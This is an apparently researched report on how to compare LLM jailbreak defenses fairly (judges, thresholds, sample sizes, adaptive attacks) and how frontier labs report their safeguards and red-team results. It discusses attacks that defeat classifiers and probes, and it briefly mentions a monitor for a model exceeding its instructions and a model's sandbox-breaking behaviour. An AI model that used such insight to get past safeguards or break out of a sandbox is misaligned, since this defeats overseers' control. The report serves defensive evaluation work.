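A researcher who only wants to choose between two defenses could argue that most of these problems cancel out within one experiment. If the experiment tests both defenses on the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, the defense that reduces the ASR by a larger percentage should be better. Luo and Han use this measure.

The reply holds up well if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every defense. Suppose the true ASR is 20% without a defense, and the judge again detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 3% of failed attacks as successes.

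| Defense | True ASR | Measured ASR | True reduction | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20.4% | – | – |
| A | 4% | 6.5% | 80% | 68% |
| B | 1% | 3.9% | 95% | 81% |
| Perfect | 0% | 3.0% | 100% | 85% |

The measured ASRs rank the two defenses correctly, as they will with any judge that flags successful attacks more often than failed ones, if the sample is large enough. But they understate the ratio between the defenses. Defense A's measured ASR is only 1.7 times as high as B's, although it lets through four times as many attacks.

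The order can change if the judge's error rates differ between defenses. Suppose A is a guard that replaces answers with a stock refusal, and the judge never counts a failed attack on A as a success. A's measured ASR falls to 3.6%. If B is a steering method and the judge still counts 3% of its broken answers as successes, B's measured ASR stays at 3.9%, so A now looks better than B. The reply is therefore weakest for comparisons between families, because different families produce different kinds of failed answers.

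The number of attempts can also change which of two defenses has the lower ASR, even with a perfect judge. Suppose one defense always stops attacks on 90% of goals and never stops them on the other 10%. Its ASR is 10% however many times the attacker tries. If a second defense gives each attempt an independent 5% chance of success on every goal, its ASR is 5% with one attempt and about 54% with 15. A guard that always gives the same verdict on a fixed prompt may behave more like the first defense, and a safety reminder that leaves the outcome to random sampling may behave more like the second.

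Large differences, such as the gap between guards and prompt changes in Luo and Han's tests, are harder to overturn. But even these may not hold in another experiment. Llama Guard's reductions of 5% and 67% were each measured within a single setup, and on Gemma 2 9B, CAST beat Surgical in one team's test and lost to it in another's. A relative reduction can show which defense did better as each team configured it, but not how either would do with different settings, models or attacks.

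## What would a fair comparison take, and why is it rarely done?

In a fair comparison, only the defense changes. Every defense protects the same models against the same attacks, which use the same harmful requests, and one judge scores all the answers. The attacker also gets the same number of attempts against each defense. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the attacks.

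Researchers must also tune each defense for each model, because a steering strength that works on one model can do nothing on another. They need to tune on prompts that are not in the test set. They should also try about as many settings for rival methods as for their own, since a defense tried with more settings has more chances to do well by luck.

A fair comparison would run each defense several times and report every run, because results can depend on luck. For example, MTK is a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 harmless and harmful reference prompts, and a random seed decides, among other things, which reference prompts it uses. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) compared 50 seeds on each of four models. The seed in MTK's published settings had the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. They draw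 no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds.

A fair comparison would also control which attacks each defense can learn from, because examples of the test attacks give a defense a large advantage. On Llama 3 8B, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling one suffix attack. Detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

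Researchers should record time and memory on the same hardware, and release every output so that others can judge them again. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that had counted as harmful under HarmBench's criteria, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. An attack success rate (ASR) alone would not show this difference. But successful jailbreaks are both the most informative outputs and the most dangerous to publish. Luo and Han released their code but kept the harmful answers private. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the verdict on every prompt and all the answers to harmless requests, and to share the harmful answers only with vetted researchers.

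### Setting every defense to the same false positive rate

Most defenses can stop more attacks by blocking more harmless requests, so an ASR means little without the matching false positive rate (FPR). Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK and a linear probe with thresholds set to flag about 1% or 5% of harmless prompts from real users. The table shows the share of attack prompts each method caught, averaged over 12 attack families.

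| Model | MTK at 1% FPR | Probe at 1% FPR | MTK at 5% FPR | Probe at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.4% | 41.6% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.0% | 28.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.9% | 18.8% | 55.4% | 40.3% |

On Llama 3, the probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, but MTK catches more at 5%. The order also reverses on Mistral. MTK gives many attacks a fairly high score but few a very high one. On Llama 3, 57% of attacks score between MTK's thresholds for 1% and 5% FPR, compared with 27% for the probe.

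Now suppose one paper tests MTK at 5% and another tests the probe at 1%. On Llama 3, MTK seems to win by 74% to 42%. If the papers swap thresholds, the probe seems to win by 68% to 17%. (Tehabsim and colleagues say that their results aren't a ranking of detectors. They also measured which prompts the detectors flagged, not how many harmful answers this prevented.)

Researchers should therefore compare methods at several matched FPRs, including one low enough for real use, because the result can depend on which FPR they choose. At a 1% FPR, no detector that reads the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although average AUROC reached 96%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a similar drop at strict thresholds for prompt injection detectors.

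A threshold that gives an FPR of 5% on one set of harmless prompts can give a very different rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give a 5% FPR on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, but MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. *SALLIE* (2026) reports a detector that met a 0.1% FPR limit on validation data and then flagged 6% of harmless text in the test. Researchers should set thresholds on realistic traffic and report the FPR each defense actually reaches. On Vicuna, for example, at a nominal FPR of 1%, MTK flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts and the probe flagged 1.2%, which may explain part of MTK's lead.

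Checking a low FPR also takes many harmless prompts. A defense with a true FPR of 1% has a 61% chance of flagging none of 50 such prompts. Even with ten false alarms in 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Defenses from different families are harder to match. A probe has a threshold, and researchers can give a guard model one by using the probability it assigns to the verdict "unsafe". They can adjust the strength of steering until the whole system refuses 1% of harmless requests. A fixed safety reminder has nothing to adjust, so they would have to measure its refusal rate on harmless requests and set the other defenses to match.

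Equal refusal rates still don't mean equal damage, because steering can make answers worse without causing refusals. A utility test that looks for this damage needs a control for ordinary variation in wording. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering defense against prompt injections, reran identical harmless prompts and compared the new answers with the old ones. Only 40–64% counted as equivalent. Without that control, the paper would have attributed this variation to steering.

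### How many answers would it take?

Suppose two defenses have true ASRs of 5% and 10%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good defenses. The standard formula for the number of prompts per defense is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For 5% and 10%, n is about 435. Small differences and low rates require far more:

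| True ASRs | Prompts per defense |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

With 100 prompts, a common size in this literature, researchers would detect a difference between attack success rates of 5% and 10% only about a quarter of the time. With 40 prompts, they would expect two successful attacks against one defense and four against the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

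Seven models, five defenses and five attacks make 175 conditions. At 435 prompts each, that is about 76,000 answers. Mitra's study, whose results are no longer supported, had the same 175 conditions, counting "no defense" as one of the five defenses, but collected only 6,300 answers, an average of 36 per condition.

Tuning the defenses can require more answers than the test itself. Suppose the researchers try ten layers at five strengths each, or a similar number of other settings, and check every setting on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. That takes 10,000 answers for one defense on one model, and 280,000 for four defenses on seven models. Giving the attacker 15 attempts per request would raise the number of test answers from 76,000 to about 1.1 million.

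Making many comparisons also increases the chance of false positives. Five defenses form ten pairs for each model and attack, or 350 pairs in total. Even if all the defenses were equally good, about 17 of these pairs would differ significantly by chance at the 5% significance level. A simple correction divides that level by ten within each group of ten pairs. This raises the number of prompts needed to about 740 per condition, or 129,000 answers in total.

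Testing every defense on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Suppose every request that gets past a defense with a 5% ASR also gets past one with a 10% ASR. Then about 155 requests are enough, instead of 435. This method doesn't reduce the number if the two defenses' failures are unrelated.

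*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis, and that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small, which makes weak results look more certain than they are. The standard test sets are too small to supply 435 distinct requests. JailbreakBench has 100, and Luo and Han took 200 from HarmBench. Adding reworded copies of a request helps little.

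Generating this much text is cheap. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, made about 1.5 million calls to rented models for roughly $1,000, with answers limited to 512 tokens. At that price, 76,000 answers would cost about $50. Longer answers would cost more, and steering requires hardware on which researchers can run the model themselves. Luo and Han used about 2,200 GPU-hours, mostly on small models or rented ones. That is a real expense, but many research groups could afford it, so the number of answers alone doesn't explain why fair comparisons are rare.

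### Closed models rule out some defenses

Probes read a model's activations and steering changes them, but outsiders can do neither with a closed model. A comparison that includes these methods must therefore use open-weight models, unless the closed model's developer runs it, as Google did with its probes for Gemini.

Researchers must either test every family of methods on open models, which may respond differently from the systems most people use, or test closed models and leave out steering and probes. Luo and Han left out steering and probes, which let them test closed models as well as open ones.

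Even with defenses that work from outside the model, they mostly avoided testing the strongest closed models, and they give three reasons. In trial runs, attacks on those models almost never succeeded, which left little for a defense to improve. Providers may also change the safeguards for individual accounts, for example by adding filters to an account flagged for repeated violations. A full set of tests would also have been expensive.

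The near-zero success rate is the hardest of these to get around. If an undefended model has an ASR of 0.2% and a defense halves it, researchers need about 23,500 prompts per condition to detect the improvement reliably. The ASR is this low partly because the tests use known, public attacks. A stronger attacker might still succeed, and an added defense might then make a visible difference.

Account-level changes can bias a comparison without anyone noticing. If researchers test one defense on Monday and another on Friday, and the provider tightens the account's filters on Wednesday, the second defense gets credit for the tighter filters. Mixing the order of the tests would spread the effect across both defenses, but the researchers still wouldn't know which safeguards were active. Luo and Han suggest using providers' red-teaming programs, where testers might be able to control the safeguards.

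### Strong attacks don't come ready-made

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run against every defense, but it tests them only against attackers who don't adapt to them. A serious test needs adaptive attacks designed for each defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past 13 defenses against inputs designed to make a machine-learning model misclassify them, even though the defenses' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. They concluded that this work can't be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses for language models with adaptive attacks and got past all of them, most with an attack success rate above 90%, though these rates aren't necessarily comparable across defenses.

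Adapting an attack to a defense doesn't always make it stronger. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google tested eight defenses against three automated attacks, and the original attack did better than the adapted version in eight of the 24 cases. A fair test should run both versions and count the result of the more successful attack, because a poorly adapted attack makes a defense look stronger than it is.

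It is also unclear what "the same attack budget" means when the attacks differ. Researchers can give every attack 1,000 queries, but they can't easily equalize the skill and thought that go into designing each one. If an expert spends a month attacking a probe and a day attacking a guard model, the guard model may look safer only because the expert spent less time on it. Spending equal hours on each would help, although an expert in one kind of defense might still make more progress against that kind.

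Adaptive testing also makes the sample sizes above hard to reach. If 100 messages from an expert who learns from each reply count as one trial, as Kaur argues, then 435 independent trials per condition would require 435 separate campaigns. In practice, researchers can estimate a method's performance precisely against known attacks but only roughly against strong attackers. A good comparison would report both estimates separately.

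Publication incentives may also discourage fair comparisons, but this is an inference, since none of these studies measured their effect. A new defense may be easier to publish than a careful test of old ones, and developers may gain little from spending weeks improving the methods they hope to beat.

### Can shared tools and borrowed settings reduce the work?

Shared software lets researchers run several defenses without rebuilding each one. PandaGuard is one such toolkit, and Luo and Han also mention AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety. IBM's *API reference* describes AI Steerability 360, which has controls for the prompt, the model's weights and internal states, and the generation of the output. It also includes benchmarks for comparing setups, so it is a natural starting point for testing prompt changes against steering.

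However, IBM's toolkit runs models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, so it doesn't give researchers access to closed ones. It also accepts only one control of each kind, so a researcher who wants to combine a safety reminder with refusal examples, as CASCADE does, would have to write a single control that does both.

Statistical software can also make good analysis easier. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles paired comparisons, related prompts and corrections for multiple tests. In its reanalysis of a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant. But such a library can't make up for a badly tuned defense or a weak attack.

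To avoid tuning a defense on every model, Helm and colleagues tune it on a few representative models and transfer it to the others. To find similar models, they send the same prompts to all the models, convert each answer to a vector that represents its content, and measure how far apart the models' answers are. They then give each new model the defense tuned on the representative model whose answers are closest to its own.

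The defense places a single example of a refused attack before each prompt. Choosing the example for each of 23 models meant testing 220 candidates on 99 attacks and keeping the one with the lowest attack success rate. That takes 21,780 answers per model, or about 500,000 in all.

Tuning on only three well-chosen models would take about 65,000. On 15 other models, the examples from these three achieved 93% of the ASR reduction available from all 23 according to a keyword judge, and 99% according to a language model. Tuning the defense directly on each of the 15 might have worked better than borrowing from the 23. Choosing the nearest model reduced ASR only slightly more than choosing another model from the same provider, by 32.7 points instead of 28.6 according to the keyword judge and 22.1 instead of 21.2 according to the language model.

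It isn't clear that this would work for other families of methods. A refusal example is text that anyone can paste into another model's prompt, but a steering vector or a probe is a list of numbers that fits one model's activations. Another model's activations may have a different length and represent refusal in a different direction. Researchers might be able to reuse the best layer or strength as a rough guide, but Helm and colleagues tested only refusal examples.

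The tuned examples also caused severe over-refusal. By the keyword judge's count, the share of 100 harmless prompts that the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks that Helm and colleagues hadn't used for tuning, harmful answers fell by about as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose. Their search minimized ASR without limiting the FPR, so it could select examples that make a model refuse almost anything. Limiting the FPR would make the test fairer, though perhaps few of the 220 examples would meet the limit.

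## How far can outsiders compare the safeguards of deployed systems?

Academic tests mostly leave out the strongest closed models, so outsiders depend largely on what the companies publish to judge how well those models' safeguards work. The main source is the system card, a report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards that the company releases with the model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described their safeguards in some detail, but measured them so differently that very few of the figures can be compared.

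### Which safeguards surround the strongest models?

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards in detail. Fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, check every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber content. If one flags something, a second model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the answer and blocks it if it is too dangerous. In higher-risk uses, an alarm from the activation classifiers also pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check clears it or stops the answer. Another monitor checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, a different danger from a user's jailbreak.

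OpenAI also varies the rules by account. It can suspend accounts it considers risky or make Astra refuse more of their requests, and it relaxes the rules for people it has vetted. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates that a security flaw is real) with ordinary access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. Any block rate for Astra therefore depends on whose account the tester uses.

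Anthropic releases one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The security company NeuralTrust says the cyber safeguards on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, combine a probe and a classifier in a cascade, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for abuse spread over many requests.

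Google's public statements are more general. Google (2026) mentions safety filters and "conditional system instructions", presumably instructions that the model receives only in certain situations. Google has also deployed probes in Gemini. Google DeepMind updated its safety framework in April 2026, but the safety report at the top of its list is the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary for that later model, notes that the model passed an early-warning threshold for cyber abilities and that mitigations remain active. This doesn't show how often the mitigations stop an attack.

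### What do the companies measure?

The table shows the main results. For Claude Opus 5.5, "Not stated" means not stated in the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| System | Reported result | Test set | Layers tested | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks refused | Fixed prompts aimed at earlier GPT models | Model alone | None named |
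| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% of harmful biology requests refused, 95.3% of harmless ones allowed | BioTIER | Model with safeguards | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria | Open-ended attacks | Whole system | Four firms; names and hours not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cyber blocks down about 60%, biology blocks down about 40% | Early use, compared with Fable 5.1 | Classifiers | None named |
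| Claude Opus 5.5 | No critical-severity cyber jailbreak found | Not stated | Cyber safeguards | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mitigations active, no rate given | – | – | – |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, provides the most useful row because it tested two OpenAI models on the same requests. Astra refused about 83% of the harmful requests and allowed about 95% of the harmless ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. SecureBio also points out that the answers that get past the safeguards vary in how dangerous they are.

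In OpenAI's own biology test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones (requests with both peaceful and harmful uses), even without any outside safeguards. Adding safeguards should not make a system refuse less, so the gap between these figures and SecureBio's 82.9% must come mainly from the choice of requests and the definition of a safe answer. If two tests of one model in one subject can differ this much, a 15-point gap between two companies' models would be very weak evidence that one is safer.

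### Can the cyber figures be set side by side?

Cyber is the best area in which to compare safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic both treat it as a major risk. OpenAI's main figure is the 91.5%, up from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's closest figure is from July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls on the models.

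Anthropic's 99% and OpenAI's 91.5% don't show that Anthropic is ahead, because the two companies tested different things. OpenAI measured the model's own refusals against many different attacks, with the production classifiers switched off. Anthropic measured a classifier against one known technique that Anthropic had every reason to prepare for. On the prompts from OpenAI's test, Astra's whole system might stop well over 91.5%, and Fable's classifier might stop far fewer than 99%.

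OpenAI's comparison between its own models is also hard to interpret. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this, and took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. However, OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

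Testing the models alone could also favor OpenAI for reasons unrelated to the safety of the finished product. OpenAI put extra work into getting Astra itself to refuse, while Anthropic seems to rely more on safeguards outside the model, at least for Opus 5.5. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra production safeguards on Claude Code and computer-use tasks, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the test. Anthropic's classifiers might have caught many of those requests. Only a test of both complete systems would show which lets more attacks through.

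False-alarm figures are just as hard to compare. In June, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of requests, but a session can contain many requests. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a block, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one block. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects than the weapons rules in that study.

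The drop in blocks for Fable 5.2 is also ambiguous. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 100 requests, of which ten were real attacks, and the new ones block 40. If all ten attacks are still among the 40, the classifiers have become much more accurate. If only four are, Anthropic may just have raised the threshold. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would support the first explanation, but a percentage change in blocks can't confirm it.

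A policy change can also reduce the number of blocks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. A classifier that no longer blocks a common activity will block fewer requests even if it is no better at recognizing attacks.

There is one figure for both companies on the same tasks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that on the FrontierBench benchmark, safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time for Fable 5, 5% for Opus 5 and never for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks are mostly legitimate, as in most tests of ability, OpenAI's classifiers interfered least with legitimate work. But a classifier that never triggers might be very precise or might miss a lot, and FrontierBench has no matching attacks to show which. This is the same problem as comparing two detectors without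 setting them to the same false positive rate.

Both companies also report that testers found no serious jailbreak, but they use different standards for what counts as serious. OpenAI's four outside firms looked for jailbreaks that got around its policies and left the model able to do the harmful task well, and found none. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block those jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that testers found none of "critical severity", which doesn't show how many less severe jailbreaks there were.

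The value of such results depends on how hard skilled people tried to break the system, as Kaur argues. OpenAI says one part of its automated testing took about 200,000 GPU-hours, but doesn't say how many hours the four firms spent. It let the firms see which stage of the system had blocked each attempt, so their failure is stronger evidence than failure by attackers without that help.

### What have outside tests found?

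The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards at several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the later model's safeguards against biological misuse, and the time required rose from minutes to hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

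The institute measured how much effort an attack on the complete system takes, which is what a defender most wants to know. But several hours is not much for a determined group, even if few groups have the institute's expertise. The finding covers only one subject and two models, and the institute has found that the strength of safeguards differs between models. The finding is also too old to cover Astra or Fable 5.2.

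Companies also get results that the public doesn't see in full. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which reproduces an OpenAI announcement, mentions more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the institute, some of which led to better classifiers or other fixes. The number of reports is a poor measure of how secure the system was, since testers with more time or better access will usually find more. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 three outside groups, the institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.

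OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of each other's models once, in August 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models that summer. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude or o3 did.

For these tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the results. This was sensible for a study of the models' own behavior, but the tests therefore compared the effects of training and left out much of what this report covers. A customer using Claude in 2025 had those outer safeguards in place, so the jailbreak results don't show which company's product was harder to misuse.

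### Would publishing more help attackers?

OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, leaving out information that attackers could use. Anthropic also withholds some information, and discusses the scope of its redactions in its *Risk Report* (2026). There is good evidence that such information helps attackers. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which OpenAI considers a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues' success against published defenses also supports this.

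This is a strong argument for keeping thresholds, detailed policies and successful jailbreaks private, but a much weaker one against publishing how many attacks a system stopped, how many harmless requests it blocked and how long the testers worked. Someone who knows that Astra let through 17% of the harmful requests in BioTIER still doesn't know which requests those were. But attackers could use a table of results by subject to find where the safeguards are weakest, so a company might reasonably publish an average and give the breakdown only to trusted testers.

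Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. Otherwise, outsiders see the company's conclusion but can't check it. For example, Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 as "comparably robust to Fable 5.1". This may well be true, but outsiders need the attack results for both models to know what it means.

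Companies could disclose their safeguards in a common format. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already compares companies' disclosures about dangerous capabilities, including the scope and methods of their tests. A similar comparison of safeguards would at least show which layers were active and who did the testing.

Producing comparable rates is harder, because if the companies published the test requests, it would be easy to train on them. An outside group could keep the requests private and run the same ones on every company's system, but it would also need a common rule for what counts as a refusal. When Fable blocks a request and an older model gives a harmless but useful answer instead, testers might disagree about whether to count a refusal or a helpful response.

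### Does any law require comparable figures?

No law or agreement in force by December 2026 appears to require companies to publish comparable figures on their safeguards. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including what role outside evaluators played. It lets developers redact information to protect security and trade secrets, and doesn't set a common test for safeguards.

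The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols and to carry out adversarial testing. But it doesn't name one safeguard test that all developers must use, and the detailed reports go to regulators instead of the public.

Voluntary promises are easier to break. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics considered a breach of commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Forrester describes a voluntary US framework under which companies share frontier models with the government before release, but this early access doesn't give outsiders any figures.

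In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stronger rules, under which government agencies or licensed outside organizations would have to test frontier models and regulators could block a release if the risk was unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). Mandatory testing could produce comparable figures, but only if the testers used the same attacks on each company's complete system and published the results.
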